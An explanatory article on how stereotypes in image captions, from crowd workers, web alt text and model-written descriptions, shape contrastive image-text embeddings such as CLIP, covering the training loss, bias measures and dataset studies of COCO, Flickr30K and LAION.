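# How Bias in Image Captions and Generated Prompts Enters Multimodal Embeddings and Affects Decisions

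## How do captions shape an image-text embedding?

An image-text embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a piece of text. A model learns to produce these lists so that those of matching images and texts are close together. For example, the list for a photograph of a dog on a beach is close to the list for the words "a dog on a beach" and far from the list for "a tax form". Image search and image sorting rely on such embeddings, which also supply the visual part of larger systems that answer questions about pictures or steer robots. The model learns what counts as a match from images paired with captions. Most of the early captions came from people who were writing web pages and weren't thinking about training a model. Their habits of description, including their stereotypes, can enter the embeddings.

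The best-known model of this kind is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) report gathering 400 million image-text pairs from the internet to train it. They looked for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 search terms, drawn largely from English Wikipedia, and took at most 20,000 pairs per term so that common subjects would not dominate. They did not otherwise filter the pairs, and they state that CLIP learned many social biases from them.

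### Two encoders and a shared space

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns pixels into a vector, a list of numbers. The text encoder does the same for a caption of up to 76 word pieces. A final matrix multiplication in each network gives both vectors the same number of entries, and CLIP then scales every vector to length one. Neither encoder has access to the other's input, so CLIP relates an image to a caption only by comparing their finished vectors.

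The comparison uses cosine similarity. For two vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

where $u\cdot v$ is the sum of the products of matching entries and $\lVert u\rVert$ is the length of $u$. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

### Contrastive training

Both encoders start with random weights, so at first the similarities mean nothing. Contrastive training gives them meaning by pulling each image towards its own caption and pushing it away from the other captions in the batch, the set of pairs that the model processes in one step. Call the number of pairs in the batch $N$, the vector of the $i$-th image $x_i$ and the vector of its caption $y_i$. The image half of the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

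$$L_{\text{image}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\cos(x_i,y_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(x_i,y_j)/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the model's probability for the right caption for image $i$ among all $N$ captions, computed from the scores with a function called the softmax. If that probability were 1 for every image, this half of the loss would be zero. The text half, $L_{\text{text}}$, uses the probability of the right image for each caption among all $N$ images, and the full loss is the average of the two halves. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each training step compared 32,768 correct pairings with more than a billion wrong ones.

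The remaining symbol, $\tau$, is the temperature, a positive number that the model learns along with its weights. A smaller $\tau$ magnifies differences between similarities. If an image has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with one caption and 0.23 with the only other, the first caption gets a probability of 57% at CLIP's starting temperature of 0.07. Training can lower the temperature to a limit of 0.01, where that probability rises to 88%. A slight bias in how the embeddings represent people can therefore produce a confident answer about them.

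Any feature of a caption that helps distinguish it from the others in the batch lowers the contrastive loss, whether or not the caption is accurate or fair. If captions of women mention looks more often than captions of men do, that pattern also lowers the loss. The encoders learn little about details that captions usually omit. OpenAI's team first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but gave this up because it was slow. A model that predicted only which words occurred, regardless of order, learned to recognise objects three times as fast, and the contrastive loss was a further four times as efficient.

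Later models change the training method but still learn from the pairing of each image with a particular text. *Firebolt-VL* (2026), which uses the encoder from SigLIP, a widely used successor from Google, notes that SigLIP replaces the softmax with a sigmoid-based loss. This loss treats each image-text pair separately as a match or a mismatch. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) keeps the softmax form for Google's small open embedding model but lengthens the list of wrong answers. It adds "hard negatives", which are chosen because they are easy to confuse with the right answer, and also compares texts with texts and images with images.

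### Zero-shot classification

After training, CLIP can sort images into categories without any further training, which is what "zero-shot" means. The procedure reuses the matching task:

1. A person lists the categories and puts each name into a sentence, such as "A photo of a dog."
2. The text encoder turns every sentence into a vector. This happens once, and the vectors serve for all later images.
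3. The image encoder turns the new image into a vector.
4. The program computes the cosine similarity between the image and each sentence, divides by $\tau$ and applies the softmax. The category with the highest probability is the answer.

In this way CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand categories, matching an earlier network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. The sentence's wording affects accuracy. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points by putting "A photo of a" before the category name, partly because a word like "crane" alone can mean a bird or a machine. They gained another 3.5 points by averaging the vectors of 80 sentences.

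The model can assign only the labels it is given, and poorly chosen labels do harm of their own. In one trial, the same team gave CLIP 10,000 face photographs from FairFace, a dataset balanced by race, gender and age. The labels were fourteen combinations of race and gender, three words for criminals and four for animals. CLIP put 35.0% of the children aged three to nine under a crime or animal label. When the team added the label "child", the figure fell to 4.3%. Each photograph's embedding was identical in both runs, so biased output depends partly on the choice of labels.

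### Where the text comes from

Text reaches these models by four routes. Human captions, mostly the alt text that web authors attach to their images, were the original source and are still used to train many encoders. Model-written captions replace or enrich them. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), for example, trained its multimodal models on captions regenerated by Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Prompts enter when someone uses the model, and can be a person's sentence, a language model's description of a class, or a set of trained vectors used in place of words. Distillation is an indirect route, in which a student model learns to match its vectors to a teacher's, as EmbeddingGemma 2 does with Google's larger Gemini Embedding 2. The student can therefore pick up what the teacher learned from captions that the student is never trained on.

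CLIP is old for its field, but its design is still widely used. Most multimodal language models (chatbots that accept images) process images with a separately pretrained encoder, according to Brown and colleagues and to *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026). A common choice is SigLIP 2, which learned from 40 billion image-text samples. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL starts from the published SigLIP 2 weights and trains them further, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The robot navigation system in *Anticipate Before Acting* (2026) leaves SigLIP frozen, so whatever the encoder learned from its captions enters the robot's input unaltered.

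Some developers are moving away from pretrained contrastive encoders. Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, trains its image encoder from scratch together with the language model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists four models with a frozen vision encoder and one, the 12B model, that works directly on patches of pixels. Brown and colleagues found that, for the same total computation, an encoder trained from scratch did as well as a pretrained one. Chen and colleagues predict that models with no encoder will catch up at around $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training, about a thousandth of what they estimate for a recent flagship model. Contrastive encoders may well become rarer in chatbots, but captions would remain part of training, since the models without an encoder in both studies also learned from images paired with text, but through a loss for predicting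 the next word.

### Three things that go by the name of bias

Writers on image-text embedding models use "bias" to mean at least three different faults, and treating evidence of one as evidence of another causes much confusion.

An association bias is a systematic link in the embedding between a social group and an unrelated concept, such as crime. A performance gap is a difference in a model's accuracy between social groups. A text shortcut is a statistical cue in the wording that lets a model answer without using the image, and it need not involve a social group. *Survey of Social Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction between "intrinsic" bias, which researchers measure in the embedding itself, and "extrinsic" bias, which they measure as unequal performance on a task.

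CLIP can distinguish men from women accurately and still associate them with different labels, so an audit that checks only its accuracy would miss those associations. Radford and colleagues asked CLIP to label photographs of members of the US Congress as men or women, and it labeled every one correctly. When they gave it the labels that three commercial image-recognition services had returned for the same photographs, it attached "executive" and "doctor" more often to men and words about hair more often to women. When they used a list of 300 occupations and accepted even very improbable labels, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

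The FairFace trial points the same way. Accuracy on gender exceeded 95% for every racial group, yet the share of faces that CLIP put under a crime label ran from 1.3% for East Asian faces to 24.9% for White ones, and the share under an animal label from zero for East Asian faces to 14.4% for Black ones. (One could call these figures a performance gap on a different task, since every such label is a mistake. That is a fair objection, and it shows that "no performance gap" always means no gap on the task somebody chose.)

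A model can perform worse on one group without associating that group with any particular concept. Suppose a model was trained on few photographs of one group, and its encoder places them imprecisely. It often mislabels that group, but its errors are spread evenly over all the labels. Accuracy is lower for the group, but no concept lies closer to it than to other groups. CLIP offers a partial real example. When classifying faces by race, it was correct for 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of faces from all other groups combined. The task doesn't test associations between race and unrelated concepts, so the gap alone isn't evidence of a stereotype, although CLIP also has stereotypes.

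Evaluators must also choose how to measure a performance gap. Lee and colleagues list several criteria, including demographic parity and equality of opportunity. Demographic parity requires a system to give a positive decision to the same share of each group. Equality of opportunity requires the same share only among people for whom the positive decision is correct. If an illness is more common in one group, a perfect diagnostic model satisfies equality of opportunity but violates demographic parity.

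The text shortcut is easiest to see where no people are involved. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small language models to answer questions about images, including scanned documents, and then replaced each image with a plain grey one. A model with a frozen SigLIP 2 encoder still ranked the right digit first for 62.4% of the digits in its answers about documents, compared with 89.9% when it had the real page. For most digits, the wording of the question and the earlier part of the answer were enough. In a version without an encoder, the loss on documents fell by 0.83 nats (the unit of the loss) over most of training, but removing the image never raised it by more than 0.11 nats, so nearly all the improvement was in modelling language. Such a model can make little use of the image even if it is equally accurate for everyone and has learned no stereotypes.

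### Measuring an association

The usual measure of association bias descends from a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words into categories. Researchers adapted it to word embeddings by putting cosine similarity in place of reaction time, and later to images. The form most useful here tests a single concept against two groups. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, give it as

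$$d=\frac{\bar s_A-\bar s_B}{\sigma_{AB}}$$

Let $w$ be the text vector of a concept, such as "a photo of a criminal", and let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of image vectors for two groups of people. Then $\bar s_A$ is the mean cosine similarity of $w$ to the images in $A$, and $\bar s_B$ is its mean similarity to those in $B$. The denominator, $\sigma_{AB}$, is the standard deviation of the similarities between $w$ and all the images in $A$ and $B$ combined.

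With invented numbers, if the mean similarity is 0.25 for group $A$ and 0.23 for group $B$, and the standard deviation is 0.02, then

$$d=\frac{0.25-0.23}{0.02}=1.0$$

*VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) follows the convention that 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and anything above 0.8 a large one, so this association is large. If the groups are the same size and the similarities in each follow a bell curve of the same width, a randomly chosen image from $A$ is closer to "criminal" than a randomly chosen image from $B$ about four times in five. Researchers often also run a permutation test, which reshuffles the items between the two sets many times and counts how often chance alone gives a difference as big.

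A fuller version of the test compares two groups with two sets of concepts, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) ran 26 such tests on 131 CLIP models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*.

Because the measure divides the difference between the means by the spread, it doesn't show the absolute size of that difference. For example, means of 0.250 and 0.248 with a standard deviation of 0.002 also give 1.0. Whether either difference would change a label depends on how close the competing labels are, which the formula doesn't include.

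The score also depends as much on the chosen words and pictures as on the model. In the 131-model study, replacing the usual pleasant and unpleasant examples with ones that people had rated moved the share of results at or above 0.2 from 67.9% to 70.2%. That overall shift is modest, but a single model's results can differ much more between text and images. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) reports a large, statistically significant negative score for gender and science in CLIP's text encoder, and a small, non-significant positive one in its image encoder. Stating the size of CLIP's gender-science bias is therefore meaningless without naming the encoder.

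A score near zero does not prove that an embedding is unbiased. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) makes this point about the original word test, which can confirm that a stereotype is present but cannot prove that there is none. A high score also doesn't identify the cause of the bias. The invented 1.0 could come from captions that call one group criminals more often, from photographs that show the group in police settings, or from a filter that removed the ordinary pictures.

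## What biases do human-written captions contain?

Bias can enter a captioned dataset in four ways. The first is selection, which determines who appears in the photographs. Caption writers introduce the other three. Omission is leaving details out. Marking is the habit of naming race or gender only when a person departs from an assumed default. Unwarranted inference is guessing a job, a relationship or a gender that the picture doesn't support.

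Much of the detailed evidence dates from 2015 to 2021 and covers two small datasets, Flickr30K and COCO, for which paid crowd workers wrote the captions. Developers have since moved to datasets with billions of texts from the web. The older studies still matter because researchers could read the captions alongside the images, which nobody can do for a whole web crawl.

### Paid annotators and web authors

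COCO has 123,287 photographs from Flickr with five captions each. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (Wang, Barocas and colleagues, 2022) quotes the instructions, which told workers to describe all the important parts of the scene, leave out past and future events, and not give people proper names. The workers don't know the people in the picture or why the photographer took it, but they must still write an acceptable caption. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, Van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017) suspect that workers sometimes mention ethnicity because the picture is dull and a very general description might be rejected.

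Web authors often know who is in the picture. Their alt text can help blind readers, attract a search engine or sell a product, and nobody enforces a standard. One caption in Conceptual Captions, a Google dataset of 3.3 million web images, reads "make a recipe that will please the whole family with this recipe!" Google's cleaning process discarded profane alt text and replaced names with types, so that "Harrison Ford" became "actor". LAION-400M is an open counterpart to CLIP's private training data. According to *Multimodal datasets* (2021), its curators took alt text from pages crawled between 2014 and 2021 and dropped every image-text pair whose CLIP similarity was below 0.3, which left about 414 million pairs. This filter checks whether the text fits the picture, but not whether it is fair.

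### Selection

Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, paid workers to label the perceived gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in 15,762 COCO images, with three workers per person. Men made up 47.4% of the people and women 23.7%; most of the rest were too unclear to label. On a six-step scale of skin types, 61.0% fell in the lighter half and 8.1% in the darker half. Only 226 images, or 1.4%, were classed as images of darker-skinned women. A model trained on these images would have few examples of darker-skinned women to learn from, even if every caption were flawless.

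*Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues) did the same for 35,347 people in Conceptual Captions and found 63.6% men, 35.1% women, 79.7% lighter-skinned and 15.7% darker-skinned people. The paper concludes that this crawled dataset is more unbalanced than COCO, since the gap between men and women is 28.5 percentage points, against 23.7 in COCO. But COCO has many more people whom the workers could not classify, and counting them in the total shrinks its gap. The ratios are higher in COCO, which has 2.0 men for every woman and 7.5 lighter-skinned people for every darker-skinned person, compared with 1.8 and 5.1 in Conceptual Captions. Both datasets are badly skewed, but these figures don't show that crawling the web made the skew worse.

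Selection also affects what people are shown doing. In Conceptual Captions, workers labelled 26.9% of the men and 5.1% of the women as doing sport, and 21% of the men and 42.8% of the women as posing. Similar counts are now possible at the scale of CLIP's training data, because *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides automatic labels for almost 200 million people in LAION-400M.

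### Omission

Human-written captions leave out some of what a picture contains, which is known as reporting bias. For example, people write "a yellow Vespa" but seldom "yellow bananas", because bananas are usually yellow. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) studied this bias by comparing captions in the COCO dataset with its separate labels for the objects in each image. Of the 73 kinds of object compared, the one most often left out was mentioned in captions only about half as often as it appeared in the pictures.

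They describe a caption as the product of two steps. Let $I$ be the image, and let $z$ be 1 if an object is present and 0 if it isn't. Then

$$P(\text{mentioned}\mid I)=\sum_{z\in\{0,1\}}P(\text{mentioned}\mid z,I)\,P(z\mid I)$$

An ordinary classifier trained on captions learns the left-hand side of the equation, whether a person would mention the object. Misra and colleagues trained a network to estimate the two factors on the right separately. This raised the mean average precision for detecting the 73 kinds of object from 63.7 to 66.8 out of 100. A network trained on the true object labels reached 76.3, so the correction recovered only part of what the captions had left out.

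Captions in web-scale data also rarely express position, number, negation or time. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) searched several training sets for words in these categories, then checked samples by hand to see whether the words described the picture. They estimate that in LAION-2B, a larger successor to LAION-400M, 0.1% of captions express a spatial relation, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% a relation in time and 1.7% a count. By comparison, the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%. Adding captions translated from other languages made a CLIP model worse on three of their four tests, and the model stayed below chance on negation.

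Caption writers can supply details they usually leave out, such as negation and time, when asked. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 COCO images under different instructions. People following COCO's own instructions wrote two captions with a negation and two about time, while those asked to include these details wrote 52 with a negation and 44 about time. When required to write longer captions, people only added more of what they already tended to mention.

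The one direct test of whether caption writers leave people out more often depending on their skin colour found no clear difference. Wang and colleagues took COCO images in which people fill more than a tenth of the frame and counted how often the human captions failed to mention them. The rates for darker- and lighter-skinned people differed by 0.03 percentage points, with a margin of error of 0.69. The test covers only whether people are mentioned, and captions could still describe the two groups differently.

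### Marking

The crowd-written descriptions in Flickr30K, which has five for each of more than 30,000 photographs, mention race more often for Asian and Black babies than for white ones. Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, sorted by hand all 697 images whose descriptions contained the word "baby". There were 504 white, 66 Asian and 36 Black babies; the other images showed no baby or fitted none of these groups. A search for phrases such as "Asian baby" and "white baby" found a racial marker for five of the white babies (just under 1%), three of the Asian babies (5%) and four of the Black babies (11%). The difference is large but rests on twelve photographs, and the search would have missed wordings such as "a Chinese infant".

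Zhao and colleagues estimate that COCO's annotators used a racial term for 0.54% of people who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared white, an eighteenfold difference. About a quarter of the captions that called someone white also mentioned a person of another race.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues then checked whether this was specific to English. They compared Dutch, German and English descriptions of 1,014 Flickr30K images, with 5,070 descriptions in each language. Dutch and German writers called people white only to contrast them with someone else in the picture, while English writers did so without such a contrast five times. The default seems to depend on who is writing. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite a Chinese dataset in which annotators called a woman middle-aged where English-speaking annotators had called her Asian, and a Japanese project whose workers called COCO's scenes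 "foreign" so often that the researchers rewrote the guidelines. Captions from more countries would therefore add other defaults without removing the existing one.

A single adjective is weak evidence of bias. Van Miltenburg points out that someone who writes "girls basketball game" may only be trying to be helpful, and that some markers refer to clothing, such as a kilt, that people wear to show they belong to a group. The bias appears only when one compares how often writers mark different groups.

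Annotators may also treat male as the default gender. In *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models*, Bhargava (2019) examined COCO images of one person where at least four of the five captions gave the same gender and none gave the other. The remaining caption used a neutral word such as "person" for 39% of the men and 31% of the women. Perhaps annotators treat "man" and "person" as nearly the same. But they also write "man" for figures too blurred to identify, and if four annotators did so while a more careful fifth wrote "person", that would produce the same pattern.

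A rough calculation from van Miltenburg's counts suggests that racial marking would have little effect on how a model learns the word "baby." White babies account for 83.2% of the baby descriptions in the counts, and removing every description with a racial marker raises that share only to about 83.6%. If a model trained on Flickr30K placed the plain word "baby" nearer to images of white babies, the main reason would be which images were selected for the dataset. Marking matters more for how a model learns racial words, because captions hardly ever describe a person as "white" and the model has few examples of that meaning.

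### Unwarranted inference

One Flickr30K photograph shows a blond woman and a bald man with crossed arms looking at each other indoors. One of its five descriptions contains only these details. The other four, including "A worker is being scolded by her boss in a stern lecture", place the pair at work or call the man her boss, although the photograph doesn't show who manages whom.

Van Miltenburg sorted such guesses into six kinds: activity, ethnicity, event, goal, relation, and status or occupation. Annotators called dark-skinned people African-American wherever the picture came from, assumed older people near children were their parents, and identified a man in a workshop as a graphics designer. The 2016 study lists such guesses but doesn't measure how common they are. The later comparison also found them in Dutch and German descriptions. Writers in all three languages called an older woman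 with an infant a grandmother, and one German writer described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians. Having five descriptions per image reduces the influence of one writer's unusual guess, but not of a guess that most annotators share.

Annotators often guess a person's gender when the image doesn't make it clear. Bhargava found a blurred COCO picture of someone doing a wheelie on a motorcycle, for which three annotators wrote "man" and two wrote "person". Three of five annotators wrote "woman" for an unidentifiable figure under a red umbrella. For a distant snowboarder, two wrote "woman", two "man" and one "snowboarder". The captions of 615 training images describe a single person but contradict each other about gender. Annotators apparently took women for men more readily than men for women. In 77 of these images, one annotator used a male word and four used female words, while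 the reverse happened in 47, even though images with five male captions outnumber those with five female captions by 5,058 to 3,012.

Contradictions between captions show only the guesses on which annotators differ. If all five annotators infer from the motorcycle that the person is a man, their captions look like solid evidence. Such guesses matter for research as well as for training, because earlier researchers had used COCO's captions to label the gender of people in its images. Zhao and colleagues compared 5,413 of these labels with their own and found that 1.4% conflicted outright. In another 32.3%, they could not reliably assign one gender, sometimes because the person was too small and sometimes because the image showed both men and women, so guesswork explains only part of this group.

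### Hateful alt text

Captions scraped from the web also contain abuse that no annotation guideline would call for. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the larger English-language dataset LAION-2B-en. They used the open-source classifier pysentimiento to estimate separately how likely each caption was to be hateful, to target a particular person or group, and to be aggressive. At least one of these probabilities exceeded 0.5 for 0.298% of the captions from LAION-400M and 0.344% of those from LAION-2B-en.

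Birhane and colleagues report this as a rise of 12%, a deliberately cautious figure that compares the lowest plausible rate for the larger set with the highest for the smaller. The central estimates give a rise of 15%. The absolute increase is about five captions in ten thousand, but the dataset is so large that this rate still amounts to many captions. They estimate that LAION-2B-en contains 7.9 to 8.6 million such captions in total. The increase may not be due to size itself. LAION also loosened its similarity filter from 0.3 to 0.28 between the two releases, which Birhane and colleagues acknowledge as a possible explanation.

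The counts also depend on the classifier. It assigned a 0.90 probability of hate to a headline claiming that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, which some readers would call hateful and others merely partisan. Birhane and colleagues knew of no research on how the classifier handles different varieties of English.

LAION's safety score uses only the image. Among pairs it rated safe, 0.24% had text that the classifier labelled as probably hateful, and some of the worst examples combined an inoffensive picture with text about sexual violence against women. Contrastive training moves the embeddings of such a picture and its text closer together.

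Paid annotators also write abusive captions. Using a word list, Zhao and colleagues found profane words, including racial, homophobic and sexist slurs, in 0.40% of COCO's training captions. A word list and a classifier measure different things, so we can't use these figures to determine which of the two sources contains more abuse. Wang and colleagues searched COCO's human captions for four specific demeaning patterns, such as calling Black men "boys", and found 178 cases. The most common was calling women "girls".

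### When an accurate caption does harm

Many captions that look biased are true. Most nurses are women, and the baby described as Asian is Asian. One can fairly argue that a model trained on such captions is learning about the world, and that correcting them would teach it something false. Van Miltenburg partly agrees, arguing that removing bias from the descriptions could make them less representative of how people describe images. A system that has to work out whom a speaker means by "baseball player" also benefits from knowing that the player is probably a man.

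The answer depends on what the picture offers the model to learn from. Let $w$ be a word in the caption, $e$ the visible evidence for that word and $g$ the person's social group. If

$$P(w\mid e,g)=P(w\mid e)$$

then the group adds nothing once the evidence is known, and a model that can make out the evidence has no need of the group. The word "tie" on a picture of a clearly visible tie is like this, even if most of the people wearing ties are men.

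Even accurate captions can teach a model to infer a job from gender. A hospital's website might correctly caption a portrait "nurse" when the sitter is wearing ordinary clothes and nothing in the picture shows the job. Across thousands of such portraits, gender is one of the few visible features that predict the word, so the contrastive loss is lower when women's faces are placed nearer to "nurse". With invented figures, if 9% of women's portraits and 1% of men's have that caption, the word is nine times as likely for a woman's portrait. This might do little damage in an image search for nurses, but a system that ranks job applicants would penalise individuals for an average difference between men and women. Alt text may be especially prone to this bias because the people who write it often know facts that the picture doesn't show.

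Accurate captions also mislead when writers record a kind of fact for one group but not another, as with the babies. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which blind and low-vision people wanted racial descriptions in some contexts, so leaving race out of every caption isn't an obvious solution.

The same team came close to testing the equality on real captions. They blanked out the people in COCO images, paired each image of a darker-skinned person with a similar scene containing a lighter-skinned one, and kept the 876 best-matched images. A program could tell the two groups apart from the human captions but not from the blanked scenes. With the captions, it scored 68.9 on a scale where guessing gives 50, and 61.8 when it used only common words and no racial terms. The captions of lighter-skinned people were also slightly more positive, at 0.073 against 0.059 on a scale from −1 to 1. But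 blanking out the people also hid their clothes and much of what they were doing, which a caption may truthfully describe. The experiment therefore shows that wording varies with skin colour in similar scenes, but not how much of that variation reflects visible differences between the people, such as their clothes or actions.

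## How much of an embedding's bias comes from its captions?

If contrastive training worked perfectly, one could calculate a model's associations just by counting pairs in its training data. Real models fall short of this, but the calculation shows which patterns in captions the loss rewards and gives a prediction to compare with researchers' measurements.

### The best possible score

Consider one image $x$ and a batch of $N$ captions. One caption came with the image, and the others came with images chosen at random. Let $p(y)$ be the share of all pairs in the dataset that have caption $y$, and $p(y\mid x)$ the share among pairs with image $x$. Write $\cos(x,y)$ for the cosine similarity of their vectors. The best score follows in five steps:

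1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption $y$ is the right one is proportional to $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$. A caption that turns up equally often with every image has a ratio of 1, so it gives no sign of belonging to this one.
2. The softmax makes the model's own probability for $y$ proportional to $\exp(\cos(x,y)/\tau)$.
3. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones, so these two quantities must be proportional to each other.
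4. Taking logarithms gives $\cos(x,y)/\tau=\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}+a(x)$. The offset $a(x)$ can differ between images, but for any one image it is the same for every caption.
5. The text half of the loss leads in the same way to $\ln\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x)}+b(y)$, with an offset for each caption. Both fractions equal $\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)p(y)}$, so $a(x)$ must equal $b(y)$ for every image and caption. That is possible only if both are the same constant.

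The result is

$$\frac{\cos(x,y)}{\tau}=\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}+\text{constant}$$

The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the image and the caption. It is zero if the two occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) states this result for CLIP's two-sided loss. *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the one-sided version, which keeps the offset for each image. That offset doesn't affect which label a model chooses for one photograph, but it could distort the association score $d$, because $d$ compares one text with photographs of different people. The text half of the loss therefore matters for measuring bias.

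*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) credits Levy and Goldberg with finding the same result in 2014, before CLIP, for word2vec, an early method of learning word embeddings. SigLIP's loss also has an optimum of this form. The loss is lowest when the model outputs the log-odds that a pair is a match, which equal the pointwise mutual information minus the logarithm of the number of wrong captions for each right one.

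### How a small gap changes a label

Suppose every image in an invented dataset shows one man or one woman. Women appear in 45% of all images and in 80% of those captioned "nurse". Suppose too that gender is the only visible feature that helps to predict the word, as in the hospital portraits described earlier. Compared with chance, "nurse" then occurs 1.78 times as often with women (0.80/0.45) and 0.36 times as often with men (0.20/0.55). The constant cancels when we subtract one score from the other, which leaves

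$$\ln\frac{0.80/0.45}{0.20/0.55}=\ln 4.89\approx 1.59$$

At CLIP's lowest temperature, 0.01, this is a difference of 0.016 in cosine similarity.

A gap of 0.016 can change the model's answer because competing labels often have scores that close. Suppose a man's portrait has a similarity of 0.242 with "nurse" and 0.250 with "doctor". The model assigns "nurse" a probability of 31% and outputs "doctor". If "doctor" has no link with gender, an otherwise identical portrait of a woman scores 0.258 with "nurse" and still 0.250 with "doctor", which raises the probability of "nurse" to 69% and changes the answer. The gap multiplies the odds of "nurse" against a gender-neutral label by nearly five, whatever the starting odds. When the evidence against "nurse" is strong enough to put its probability at 1%, the gap raises it only to about 5%, and the answer stays the same.

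The ideal gap depends on how often each group's pictures carry the word, not on how many pictures each group has. Duplicating every man's picture and caption would lower women's share of the "nurse" images from 80% to 67%, but the gap would still be $\ln 4.89$. So a shortage of women in a dataset doesn't by itself create an association in an ideal model. Uneven selection creates one, for example if a crawl finds women mainly in hospitals and men everywhere.

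### Where real models depart from the ideal

A real embedding has too few dimensions to match the pointwise mutual information of every image-caption pair. These values form a table with a row for each image and a column for each caption. If the vectors have $D$ entries, every row in the model's version of the table is a weighted sum of at most $D$ basic rows, plus one more for the constant. Uesaka and colleagues point out that a perfect match could need more dimensions than the data has distinct instances, which isn't feasible. According to *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2026), changing the temperature doesn't help because it rescales the basic rows without adding any.

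Li and colleagues show that the $D$-dimensional approximation with the smallest squared error keeps the $D$ strongest patterns in the table. Its error depends on the strength of the patterns it discards. This probably favours broad associations. A link between gender and work that appears in millions of captions is a strong pattern, but a link between a rare word and a small group may be too weak to be kept. Neither team measured social bias, so this is an inference from the mathematics.

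The loss of detail seems to reduce accuracy modestly. When Uesaka and colleagues represented each input by a weighted set of vectors instead of a single vector, the average accuracy of simple classifiers trained on the embeddings rose from 77.9% to 79.1% across 13 image datasets.

Limited data also matters. For an image and a caption that never occur together, the ideal score is minus infinity, which no cosine can reach. A model has to score nearly all such pairs based on similar images and similar words. Even the test sentence "a photo of a nurse" may rarely have appeared as a real caption.

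### Counting people in LAION-400M

To compare counts with embeddings, researchers need to know who appears in the training images. Girrbach and colleagues provided this information for LAION-400M in a 2026 ICLR paper. A detection model, YOLO11, drew about 277 million boxes around people. The team kept the 199.9 million boxes that were at least 30 pixels on each side, because they had found that a model's gender labels agreed with human ones about 90% of the time at that size. Classifiers trained for the purpose then labelled each person's perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity, with "unclear" as an option. Another model, InternVL3-8B, wrote a description of each person.

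About 42% of the boxes are labeled as men and 35% as women, so women are about 45% of the people with a gender label, as in the nurse example. White people are the largest racial group at roughly 28% of boxes, about four times the share for Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear racial label.

The labels come from models that may have learned stereotypes. If a classifier labels a blurred figure as a woman because of the hospital scrubs, the count will overstate the link between women and nursing in the pictures, which is also the direction of CLIP's own bias. The team used agreement between several models and comparisons with human labels to limit such errors, though agreement can't reveal a mistake that all the models make. On two test sets, the person detector worked about equally well for each group.

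The team then searched the alt text for 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "terrorist" and "arrest", and compared the people in the matching images with those in the full dataset.

| Perceived group | Change in share among images with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
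| East Asian | −22% |

People labelled Middle Eastern are therefore about three times as common in these images as in the whole dataset. The difference in log ratio between them and White people is $\ln(3.06/0.78)$, about 1.37. If nothing else in the pictures predicted the words, an ideal model at a temperature of 0.01 would place crime words 0.014 closer to images of Middle Eastern people than to images of White people, nearly as large a gap as in the nurse example.

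A caption can match the list without calling the person in the picture a criminal. The person might be a police officer, a lawyer or a victim, and the list includes ambiguous words such as "battery" and "conviction". These captions may be accurate news reports, but the loss still rewards the association.

Part of the pattern may come from the choice of pictures, since it also appears when one model describes everyone. In InternVL3-8B's descriptions, crime words are rare, at 0.1% to 0.3%, but still about twice as common for people labelled Middle Eastern as for those labelled White. Girrbach and colleagues note that images of people who look Middle Eastern often show armed conflict. They also acknowledge that the effect of the pictures is hard to separate from the describing model's own bias.

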